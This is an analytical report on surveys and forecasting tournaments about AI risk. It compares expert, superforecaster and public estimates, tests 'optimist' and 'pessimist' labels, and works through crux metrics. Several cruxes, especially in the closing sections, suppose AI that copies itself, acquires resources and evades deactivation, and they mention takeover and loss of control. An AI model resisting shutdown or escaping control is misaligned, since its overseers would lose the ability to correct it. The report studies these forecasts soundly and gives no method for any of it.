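The groups agreed more about priorities. Hadshar and the institute compared how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI.

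Months of argument hardly changed either side's views. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence like ideal reasoners, but less so if they mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since they were unlikely to face embarrassment over a forecast for 2100. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones.

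Some participants had simpler explanations for why the two groups didn't converge. By the time the experts and superforecasters met, many were tired after months of forecasting, and online comments were a poor way to discuss a complicated subject. Team loyalty may also have made people stubborn. Experts dropped out much more often than superforecasters (51% versus 19%), so the experts who finished were probably more committed to the subject than those who started. The failure to converge is good evidence that this format didn't settle the disagreement, but weaker evidence that a better format couldn't.

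Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to be less worried. Among the AI experts, the top fifth gave extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.24%, compared with 3% for the whole group. This is weak evidence that better judges worry less, because the top fifth contained only five experts. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were more accurate at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known better. They were no more accurate than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

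### Whose forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about AI progress, and both groups had underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
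| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, the product of the ratios between the two columns. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The two averages favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

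The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. A typical score in that sample would have ranked near the bottom 3% of the tournament.

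Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow trends or rare events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. For questions about AI progress, a survey should therefore report the group's median next to a simple extrapolation.

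The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the others.

This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for distant questions. A person's average score on questions about hydrogen, nuclear weapons and language models may not measure skill at forecasting AI, and four related AI questions are too few to identify who has that skill. A forecaster could also predict AI test scores perfectly and still misjudge whether a more capable system would be dangerous.

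The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress weakens one reason for their low estimates. After the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. When the institute asked them to assume that it would, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The median among AI experts who answered the same follow-up question rose from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters had expected AI to advance quickly, they would still have been much less worried than the experts.

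More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### The expert panel in 2026

LEAP began in June 2025 with a broader group of experts. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry, whom the institute picked as the kind of people policymakers would consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly questions. The institute ties part of the pay to accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

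The four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts of AI progress, so replacing economists with computer scientists would have changed the results little. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who can recruit only one kind, but only for questions about progress and adoption. The first three surveys didn't test whether the four kinds also agree about extinction.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups about harm and benefit. The results come from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

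| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share who expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median year in which AI can do 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than the experts do on the software question, whereas in 2022 they expected less from AI than the experts did. They were also the most likely to forecast a major harm and the most likely to expect a good effect overall. These views are compatible, since someone can think an accident that kills 50 people is probable and still expect AI to do more good than harm.

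A panel can show whether the same people have changed their minds, which separate surveys of different people can't. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed researchers from an earlier survey and found their forecasts of human-level machine intelligence stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated questioning may also help distinguish real changes of mind from noise and identify which experts respond best to new evidence.

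In two LEAP surveys about nine months apart, experts and superforecasters rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among the 264 who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their rating by less than one level, but some changed theirs much more than the averages changed, with 15% going up and 11% going down by more than one level.

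The panel may still be underestimating progress. When it started answering in April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took human experts about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to estimate catastrophic risk under two scenarios. With slow AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. With rapid progress, the median estimate was 10%. The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the estimate for 2030 rises more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%.

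The tournament's AI experts had given 12% for almost the same event without assuming either scenario. This doesn't show that experts became less worried between 2022 and 2026, because the tournament had attracted many people who already worked on existential risk, while LEAP looked for prominent people in four professions. To measure a change, the Forecasting Research Institute would have to put the same question to the same people. The institute chose the 22 participants in its later adversarial collaboration because they disagreed, so their answers can't show how common either view is.

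### Experts and the public

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts, conducted in the summer and autumn of 2024. Pew asked about feelings and expectations, but not about the probability of a catastrophe.

| | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
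| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Think AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Very or extremely concerned about losing human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Very or extremely concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |

Experts and the public differed greatly on excitement about AI and on jobs, but hardly at all on inaccurate information and bias. Both groups were also more worried that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Calling experts optimists and the public pessimists would hide this agreement.

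The make-up of the expert sample explains some of the difference between experts and the public. Among experts, 53% of men but 30% of women were more excited than concerned. The overall figure of 47% implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the figure would have been about 42%, still far above the public's 11%. Trust also varied by employer, with 60% of experts at universities having little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A survey that recruited mainly through company laboratories would therefore make experts look more trusting.

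Pew's figures are two years old, and its question is very different from LEAP's. Pew found the public much more concerned than experts, but in LEAP the public gave a major AI-driven harm by 2050 a 35% chance, and experts gave it 62%. Whether the public looks more pessimistic than experts therefore depends on which survey is used. One likely reason for the difference is that many people worry about nonlethal harms, such as losing their jobs or their contact with other people.

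## Testing whether the labels match the estimates

Individuals can be as hard to classify as optimists or pessimists as the experts and the public in the Pew and LEAP surveys. Someone who identifies as an optimist might expect more harm than someone who identifies as a pessimist, and a survey can measure how common such pairs are.

### What would count against the labels

If the labels are short names for low and high estimates of harm, optimists should give lower estimates than pessimists. A researcher who knows someone's estimate should also learn nothing more from the label. For example, optimists and pessimists who both put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% should be equally likely to support a pause or to expect great benefits from AI.

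Suppose 400 people all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and half call themselves optimists and half pessimists. If 40% of each group support a pause in AI development, the label doesn't help predict who supports it. If 25% of the optimists and 60% of the pessimists support one, the label reflects something besides the estimate, such as values or temperament.

The labels would also fail if the two groups' estimates overlapped heavily. To measure this, a researcher can pair every optimist with every pessimist, leave out ties, and calculate the share of pairs in which the pessimist gives the higher estimate. The share is 100% if the labels match the estimates perfectly and about 50% if they are unrelated to them.

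The labels have to come from something other than the estimates. If a researcher defines optimists as people with estimates below 10%, optimists will have lower estimates by definition. Labels based on self-descriptions, press reports or answers to other questions avoid this problem.

Rough estimates can make a label look more informative than it is. Someone who wavers between 2% and 10% and someone who wavers between 10% and 40% may both write 10%. The second person is more likely to call herself a pessimist, so the label will seem to add information beyond the estimate even if it depends only on how much harm people expect. Asking for the estimate in two different formats would reduce this problem.

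### Good and bad expectations in one person

AI Impacts' 2023 survey included a question about five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, and 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues call these people "net optimists", but 48.4% of them gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Among net pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

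Two invented researchers show how this can happen:

| Long-run effect on humanity | Priya | Stefan |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 30% | 5% |
| On balance good | 25% | 15% |
| Neutral | 20% | 35% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 43% |
| Extremely bad | 10% | 2% |

Priya, who gives good outcomes a 55% chance and bad ones 25%, is a net optimist. Stefan, who gives them 20% and 45%, is a net pessimist. Yet Priya gives an extremely bad outcome five times the probability that Stefan does. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and they concluded that a single axis from optimism to pessimism can't represent such views.

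The label is still related to the estimates. About 78% of the researchers who were net pessimists or evenly balanced gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 48.4% of net optimists. The 78% is calculated from the whole sample, in which 57.8% gave at least 5%. Net optimists account for about 33 of those percentage points (68.3% × 48.4%), which leaves about 25 for the other 31.7% of researchers. But net optimists make up about 57% of the researchers who gave at least 5%, because they are such a large share of the sample.

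If we pair a random net optimist with a random researcher from the rest, the net optimist's estimate is below 5% and the other researcher's is above it in 40% of pairs, as we would expect from the labels. The reverse is true in 11% of pairs, and both estimates are on the same side of 5% in the remaining 49%.

Even this modest match is partly due to arithmetic. The label and the estimate come from the same answer, in which the probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anyone who puts 50% or more on extremely bad outcomes can't be a net optimist. A label from another source would probably match the estimate less well.

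Completely one-sided optimism is rare. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, only 11% of AI researchers gave good outcomes the full 100%.

We can use AI Impacts' latest survey to compare estimates with views on policy. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. On the plain version of the question, the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

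While 51% gave estimates of 10% or more, only 34% chose a slower pace. More research on AI safety was much more popular, with 72% in favour. If similar people answered the questions about risk and pace, at least a third of those with estimates of 10% or more did not choose a slower pace. So people with high estimates don't reliably want to slow down, and calling everyone who wants faster progress an optimist would probably include some of them.

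### What researchers and the public disagree about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University College London (UCL) survey that 4,260 AI researchers answered in the summer of 2024. The team took some of the questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, to compare researchers with the public.

| | AI researchers | UK public |
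|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or equal the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| Don't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

The two groups disagreed much less about which harms to expect. Both put disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime in the top three. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction. Calling the researchers optimists and the public pessimists would therefore mainly describe their disagreement about benefits.

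People who rank risks in the same order can still disagree about how severe they are. Two people can both put cybercrime third while one expects losses a hundred times as large as the other does. The comparison is also between a worldwide sample and a British one, although O’Donovan and colleagues checked their UK respondents and found no substantial differences. The 4,260 researchers are only 4.3% of the 99,516 people invited; the published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

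The best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of researchers named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention paid to long-term, speculative risks.

It is good evidence of what researchers prioritize, but poor evidence of how likely they think each risk is. A researcher who thinks AI-assisted fraud is certain and extinction has a 10% chance might well name fraud. The UCL team also counted worries about alignment and control (4%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately, though many people see these as routes to an existential catastrophe. Counting all three gives about 8% at most. Portfolio similarly notes that someone can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about other problems day to day.

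O'Donovan and colleagues object that surveys asking for probabilities hide the uncertainty and diversity among scientists. This is a fair complaint about a single P(doom) figure, but it applies less to the question about five outcomes, which revealed mixed expectations that a question about one worry could not have.

Just over half the researchers surveyed (51%) thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, they were more likely than the others to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. But they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't think AGI inevitable). This group was therefore more optimistic on two measures and more pessimistic on a third. Perhaps people who expect very powerful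 AI expect it to have larger effects, both good and bad. However, these percentages describe the whole group, so they don't show whether the researchers who favoured fast development were also the ones most worried about existential risk or alignment.

### Rating risks and benefits separately

Tech Brew splits the 87% into 54% who saw more benefits than risks and 33% who saw the two as roughly equal. That 33% could include people who expect a lot of both and people who expect little of either.

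The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports separate ratings of AI's risks and benefits. In 2025, 57% of Americans rated the risks for society as high and 25% rated the benefits as high, including 15% who did both. Of those who rated the benefits as high, 60% also rated the risks as high, compared with 56% of everyone else, so knowing how someone rates the benefits hardly helps to predict how they rate the risks.

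The comparison changes slightly if people who weren't sure are left out. 11% were unsure about the risks. If all of them were also unsure about the benefits, then without them most enthusiasts for the benefits (60%) would still see high risks, compared with 66% of others.

Most people who rated the risk as high in this survey weren't predicting catastrophe either. When Pew asked for their main reason, 27% said that AI would erode human abilities and connections. Another 17% of this group, or about a tenth of all Americans, mentioned the difficulty of controlling AI.

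AI scientists are even more likely than the public to see both high risks and high benefits in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Luye Bao and two co-authors grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how similar their answers were. The largest group, with 40.9% of the scientists, saw high risks and high benefits, while another 20.6% were simply positive about AI. In a comparable survey of the public, 21.2% saw high risks and high benefits, and 4.4% were simply positive.

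In a German study, risks and benefits were more closely linked. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public about 71 scenarios, from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios for benefit, personal risk and overall value, meaning how good or bad it would be if the scenario came true. The answers date from early 2023, according to *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026), which covered the version of the study in the journal *AI & SOCIETY*.

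A correlation of −1 between risk and benefit would mean that benefit ratings fall in a straight line as risk ratings rise, and a correlation of 0 would mean no such pattern. Brauner and colleagues found these:

| Correlation between | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and benefit | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Risk and overall value | −0.42 | −0.75 |
| Benefit and overall value | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one rating that is associated with the other. Among experts, risk ratings account for about 17% of the variation in overall value, and benefit ratings for about 51%. Among the public, the figures are 56% and 76%. So if "optimist" means someone with a favourable overall view of AI, the label is a poor predictor of how risky an expert thinks AI is, but a much better predictor for the public.

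Petrova explains the link between risk and benefit by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut that leads people to see things they find useful as safer. The random choice of scenarios may also have strengthened the link, because someone who happened to get mostly unpleasant ones would rate the risks high and the benefits low, whatever their stance on AI. This can't fully explain why the link was stronger among the public, since both groups got their scenarios in the same way.

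The German study also comes close to testing whether a label adds anything. On a scale from −100 to +100, experts rated the scenarios' overall value at −4 on average and the public at −20. When Brauner and colleagues calculated the gap between experts and members of the public who gave the same risk and benefit ratings, it shrank from 16 points to about 4. The published averages fit their equation only if the public is slightly more positive than the experts in this second comparison.

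In this study, the experts' more favourable view came entirely from their lower risk ratings and higher benefit ratings. Their risk ratings alone could not have explained it, because benefits counted about twice as much as risks in the calculation. The test is also indirect, because "expert" isn't a label for a stance on AI and a personal risk rating isn't a probability of catastrophe.

Petrova correctly calls the experts more optimistic than everyday citizens, but "optimistic" is relative here, because the experts' average of −4 was slightly below neutral.

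### The same 10% under different labels

In 2019 Rohin Shah estimated a 10% chance of failure, and in 2022 Paul Christiano gave a figure of 10–20%. These look like the same estimate with opposite labels. AI Impacts interviewed Shah for a series on researchers who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI, while Christiano called his own figure "high enough to obsess over".

This example is weaker than it looks because only Christiano's figure includes the benefit of extra work on alignment. Shah expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to fix safety problems as they came up, even without that extra work. If the extra work halved the risk, for example, Christiano's estimate without it would be 20–40%, or two to four times Shah's. Christiano was probably the more worried of the two.

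However, Christiano was one of the five people in the same interview series described as optimists relative to researchers such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A 20% estimate is low compared with those researchers' estimates but high compared with the median of 5% among AI researchers.

A label can also go out of date. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, September 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Few people would now call this an optimist's view, but he gave no percentage there, so nobody can calculate how far his estimate has moved.

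Recent estimates of about 10% have come with very different descriptions:

| Who | Estimate | What it covers | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah, 2019 | 10% | AI systems that are not safe, without additional intervention | relatively optimistic |
| Paul Christiano, 2022 | 10–20% | irreversible catastrophe, with work on alignment | "high enough to obsess over" |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years | part of the "doomers'" return |
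| Neel Nanda, 2026 | at least 10% | human extinction | absurdly high, in his own view |

The description of Hubinger's estimate comes from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. It defines doomers as people who predict a catastrophic outcome from AI, and lists his statement among the events that renewed public attention to their fears. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance doesn't fit that definition, because they expect humanity to survive. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* avoids the problem by putting the number in the headline and calling Hubinger a safety researcher.

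Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, gave his figure in a series of interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. He might therefore count as an optimist about his own work, even though he finds his estimate alarming. Geoffrey Irving, in the same series, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, so the label "worried employee" covers estimates ranging at least from about 10% to 50%.

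These four cases show that similar estimates can be given different labels, but not how often this happens, because the cases were chosen for that similarity.

### Groups that differ enormously

The strongest evidence for the labels comes from groups at the extremes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned and skeptical groups' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 differed by a factor of 250. But the institute chose the groups for their disagreement, so the result shows that people with such different views exist without showing that the labels "optimist" and "pessimist" would have identified them.

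Groups that form around a workplace or an interest provide a fairer test. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which covers 44 people, had correctly predicted that MIRI staff would give much higher estimates than the others. In February 2026, a group of 59 people about to attend a summit on existential security gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

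*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found an even larger difference. Before an event about AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's mean estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, and the median answer was in the 40–60% band. The AI researchers' median on a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Some of the gap may exist because the Harvard version added the word "unimpeded" and offered bands instead of a blank space, and because the surveys were more than two years apart. But these differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap in medians, and people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are probably more worried than most.

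So a label can work very well at the extremes and badly in between. Suppose 1,000 people give an estimate for extinction and say whether they are optimists or pessimists:

| Estimate | People | Call themselves pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 200 | 20 |
| 1% to under 5% | 300 | 90 |
| 5% to under 20% | 300 | 120 |
| 20% to 50% | 150 | 90 |
| Above 50% | 50 | 45 |

Among the 250 people in the top and bottom rows, guessing that the optimists' estimates are below 1% and the pessimists' above 50% is right 90% of the time. Among the 600 people with estimates between 1% and 20%, guessing that the optimists are below 5% and the pessimists above it is right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Researchers sampling from the same 1,000 people would therefore find that the labels match the estimates if they recruited from the ends, but not if they recruited from the middle.

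### Where the match holds

The labels are most reliable for well-known people and organisations with extreme views, as long as "pessimist" means someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely.

Among AI researchers in general, "optimist" is a less informative label than "pessimist". In the 2023 survey, 58% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of net optimists and 78% of respondents who weren't net optimists. The figure for net optimists is closer to the overall figure because most respondents are net optimists.

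Among the general public, at least in Germany in 2023, people with a more negative overall view of AI also rated its risks higher. But the harm people have in mind is often the loss of skills or human contact, so their overall view can't replace a direct question about extinction. Among AI safety specialists, an "optimist" is someone less worried than some of their colleagues, who can easily still see a 10% or 20% chance of disaster.

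If "optimist" and "pessimist" refer to the balance of benefits and risks, or to support for faster development, the labels match people's risk estimates only weakly. Someone may want AI sooner because she expects it to cure diseases, and still think it more dangerous than opponents of faster development do. To find out how much of a self-chosen label the risk estimate leaves unexplained, a researcher would have to ask the same people which label they choose, how likely they think a stated harm is, what benefits they expect and which policy they prefer.

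## Finding the points on which the sides disagree

When the Forecasting Research Institute began its adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptical group's was 0.1%. The reason for this gap isn't clear from the estimates alone. The groups may have expected AI to improve at different speeds, or they may have agreed about the speed but disagreed about whether people could control the result.

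Researchers have used two methods to study why the sides disagree. The institute brought opponents together and asked which future events would change their minds. Three business-school researchers used language models to break down arguments that people had already made on a podcast into their parts.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's project, which ran in April and May 2023. A journal version followed in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. After the 2022 tournament failed to bring experts and superforecasters into agreement, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk, and others that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The new project gave a small group much more time to spend on AI risk alone.

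The eleven skeptics came from the tournament; nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the institute or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. The concerned group was made up of eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the institute expected them to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended or approved the members of this group.

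An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is narrower than the definitions in the first section. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people wouldn't count.

Participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On the call they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Participants and the institute came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and developed four questions for forecasts that took about an hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

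| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The difference between the medians shrank by a fifth, but the debate seems to explain little of this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had moved some probability to an AI takeover that wouldn't meet the definition of a catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Only one mentioned a better understanding of some evidence about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

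Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. For example, both groups reported that skeptics stress how hard it would be to kill everyone and concerned people stress how hard alignment is. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that the groups understood each other. The evidence would be stronger if the institute had asked participants to judge the other side's summaries of their views.

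A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the skeptics also left out an important argument when they summarised the concerned group's views. This argument, the first on the concerned group's list, is that survival requires many things to go right. It mirrors the skeptics' own argument that extinction requires many things to go wrong. The two arguments can lead to very different estimates. If five independent conditions each have a 50% chance of being met, the probability of extinction is about 3% if extinction requires all five, and about 97% if survival requires all five.

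### How much a crux tells one person

A good crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to make a difference. The institute combines the two in a measure called the value of information, which is the average amount of uncertainty that the answer would remove. The uncertainty in a probability p is its entropy:

H(p) = −p × log₁₀(p) − (1 − p) × log₁₀(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when someone is certain either way, and highest at 50%. If c is the probability that the crux happens, then:

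value of information = H(estimate now) − [c × H(estimate if it happens) + (1 − c) × H(estimate if it doesn't)]

This formula reproduces the published result for Alice, an invented person in the institute's report. She puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happened, she would raise her estimate to 28%.

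| | Probability | Alice's estimate of a catastrophe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 20% | 0.2173 |
| The crux happens | 35% | 28% | 0.2575 |
| The crux doesn't happen | 65% | 15.7% | 0.1888 |

The 15.7% follows from Alice's other estimates. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to her present one, so it is (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65. The average entropy after the answer is 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1888 = 0.2128, which makes the value of information about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether a catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.2173 of her present entropy, so the crux gives her about 2% as much information. This was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

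Suppose Marta puts the chance of a catastrophe at 3%, and would say 3% whether or not AI learned to copy itself. All three entropies are the same, so the value of information is zero however likely self-copying is. Self-copying therefore isn't a crux for her, even if the subject fascinates her.

Someone may give a crux a value of zero because they think it irrelevant, or because they find the opposing arguments about it equally strong. The institute asked participants how a year of worldwide economic growth above 15% by 2070 would change their estimate of the risk. Ten said it would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that AI was becoming dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI.

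### How much a crux narrows the gap

Two people may both learn a lot from an answer and still be as far apart as before. The institute therefore has a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is the average reduction in the disagreement between two people. It measures disagreement by asking how much each person's forecasting score would improve if they adopted the other's estimate and the other turned out to be right. For estimates p and q, the sum of the two improvements is:

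D(p, q) = (p − q) × [ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − ln(q ÷ (1 − q))]

The value of discrimination is then:

D(now) − [w × D(if the crux happens) + (1 − w) × D(if it doesn't)]

The two people usually disagree about how likely the crux is, so w is the geometric mean of their odds, converted back into a probability.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a skeptic and a participant from the concerned group, given the aliases Blake and Yael. The crux is whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar organisation, will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can plan how to copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory.

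| | Blake | Yael | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if the crux happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Probability of the crux | 15% | 31.5% | 22.2% combined |

D is 1.135 now, 1.603 if the crux happens and 0.923 if it doesn't. The weighted average of the last two is about 1.074, roughly 5% less than now, which agrees with the published 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues also express this as a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, apparently by taking 5.35% off 22.7. Averaging the differences in the last column directly gives about 21.7, so the expected reduction is closer to 1.0 percentage points than to 1.2.

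If METR found these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael's estimate would rise by 7.6 points and Blake's would hardly move. Their views would move closer only if METR did not find them, because Yael would then be less worried.

The expected difference narrows only because Yael and Blake disagree about how likely the crux is. It stays at 22.7 points when weighted by Yael's probability of 31.5%, but falls to 20.9 when weighted by Blake's 15%. In effect, Blake expects events to move Yael's estimate closer to Blake's, and Yael doesn't. In general, if two people give a crux the same probability, and their future estimates average out to their present ones, the measure can't show any average narrowing.

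The same feature can make a crux look more divisive than it is. Riley, in the concerned group, put the chance of a catastrophe at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic, put it at one in a billion. The crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimates had halved. Riley gave this a 20% chance and would lower the 30% estimate to 15% if it happened, or raise it to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire gave it a 1% chance and wouldn't change her estimate in either case.

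By the institute's measure, this crux would increase their disagreement by 10.33% on average. But Riley's expected estimate is still 30% (0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 33.8%), so Riley expects no change in the difference. Nearly all the increase comes from including Claire's low probability in the weight.

### The strongest cruxes

These are the groups' median answers for five cruxes that resolve by 2030. Each estimate is the chance of an existential catastrophe if the event happens. The initial medians were 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the skeptics.

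| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: estimate if it happens | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can plan to copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
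| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

The METR question was expected to reduce disagreement the most. Some version of it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The skeptics' estimates would rise tenfold if METR found the abilities, but the skeptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Most of the expected reduction therefore comes from concerned participants who would worry less if years passed without one.

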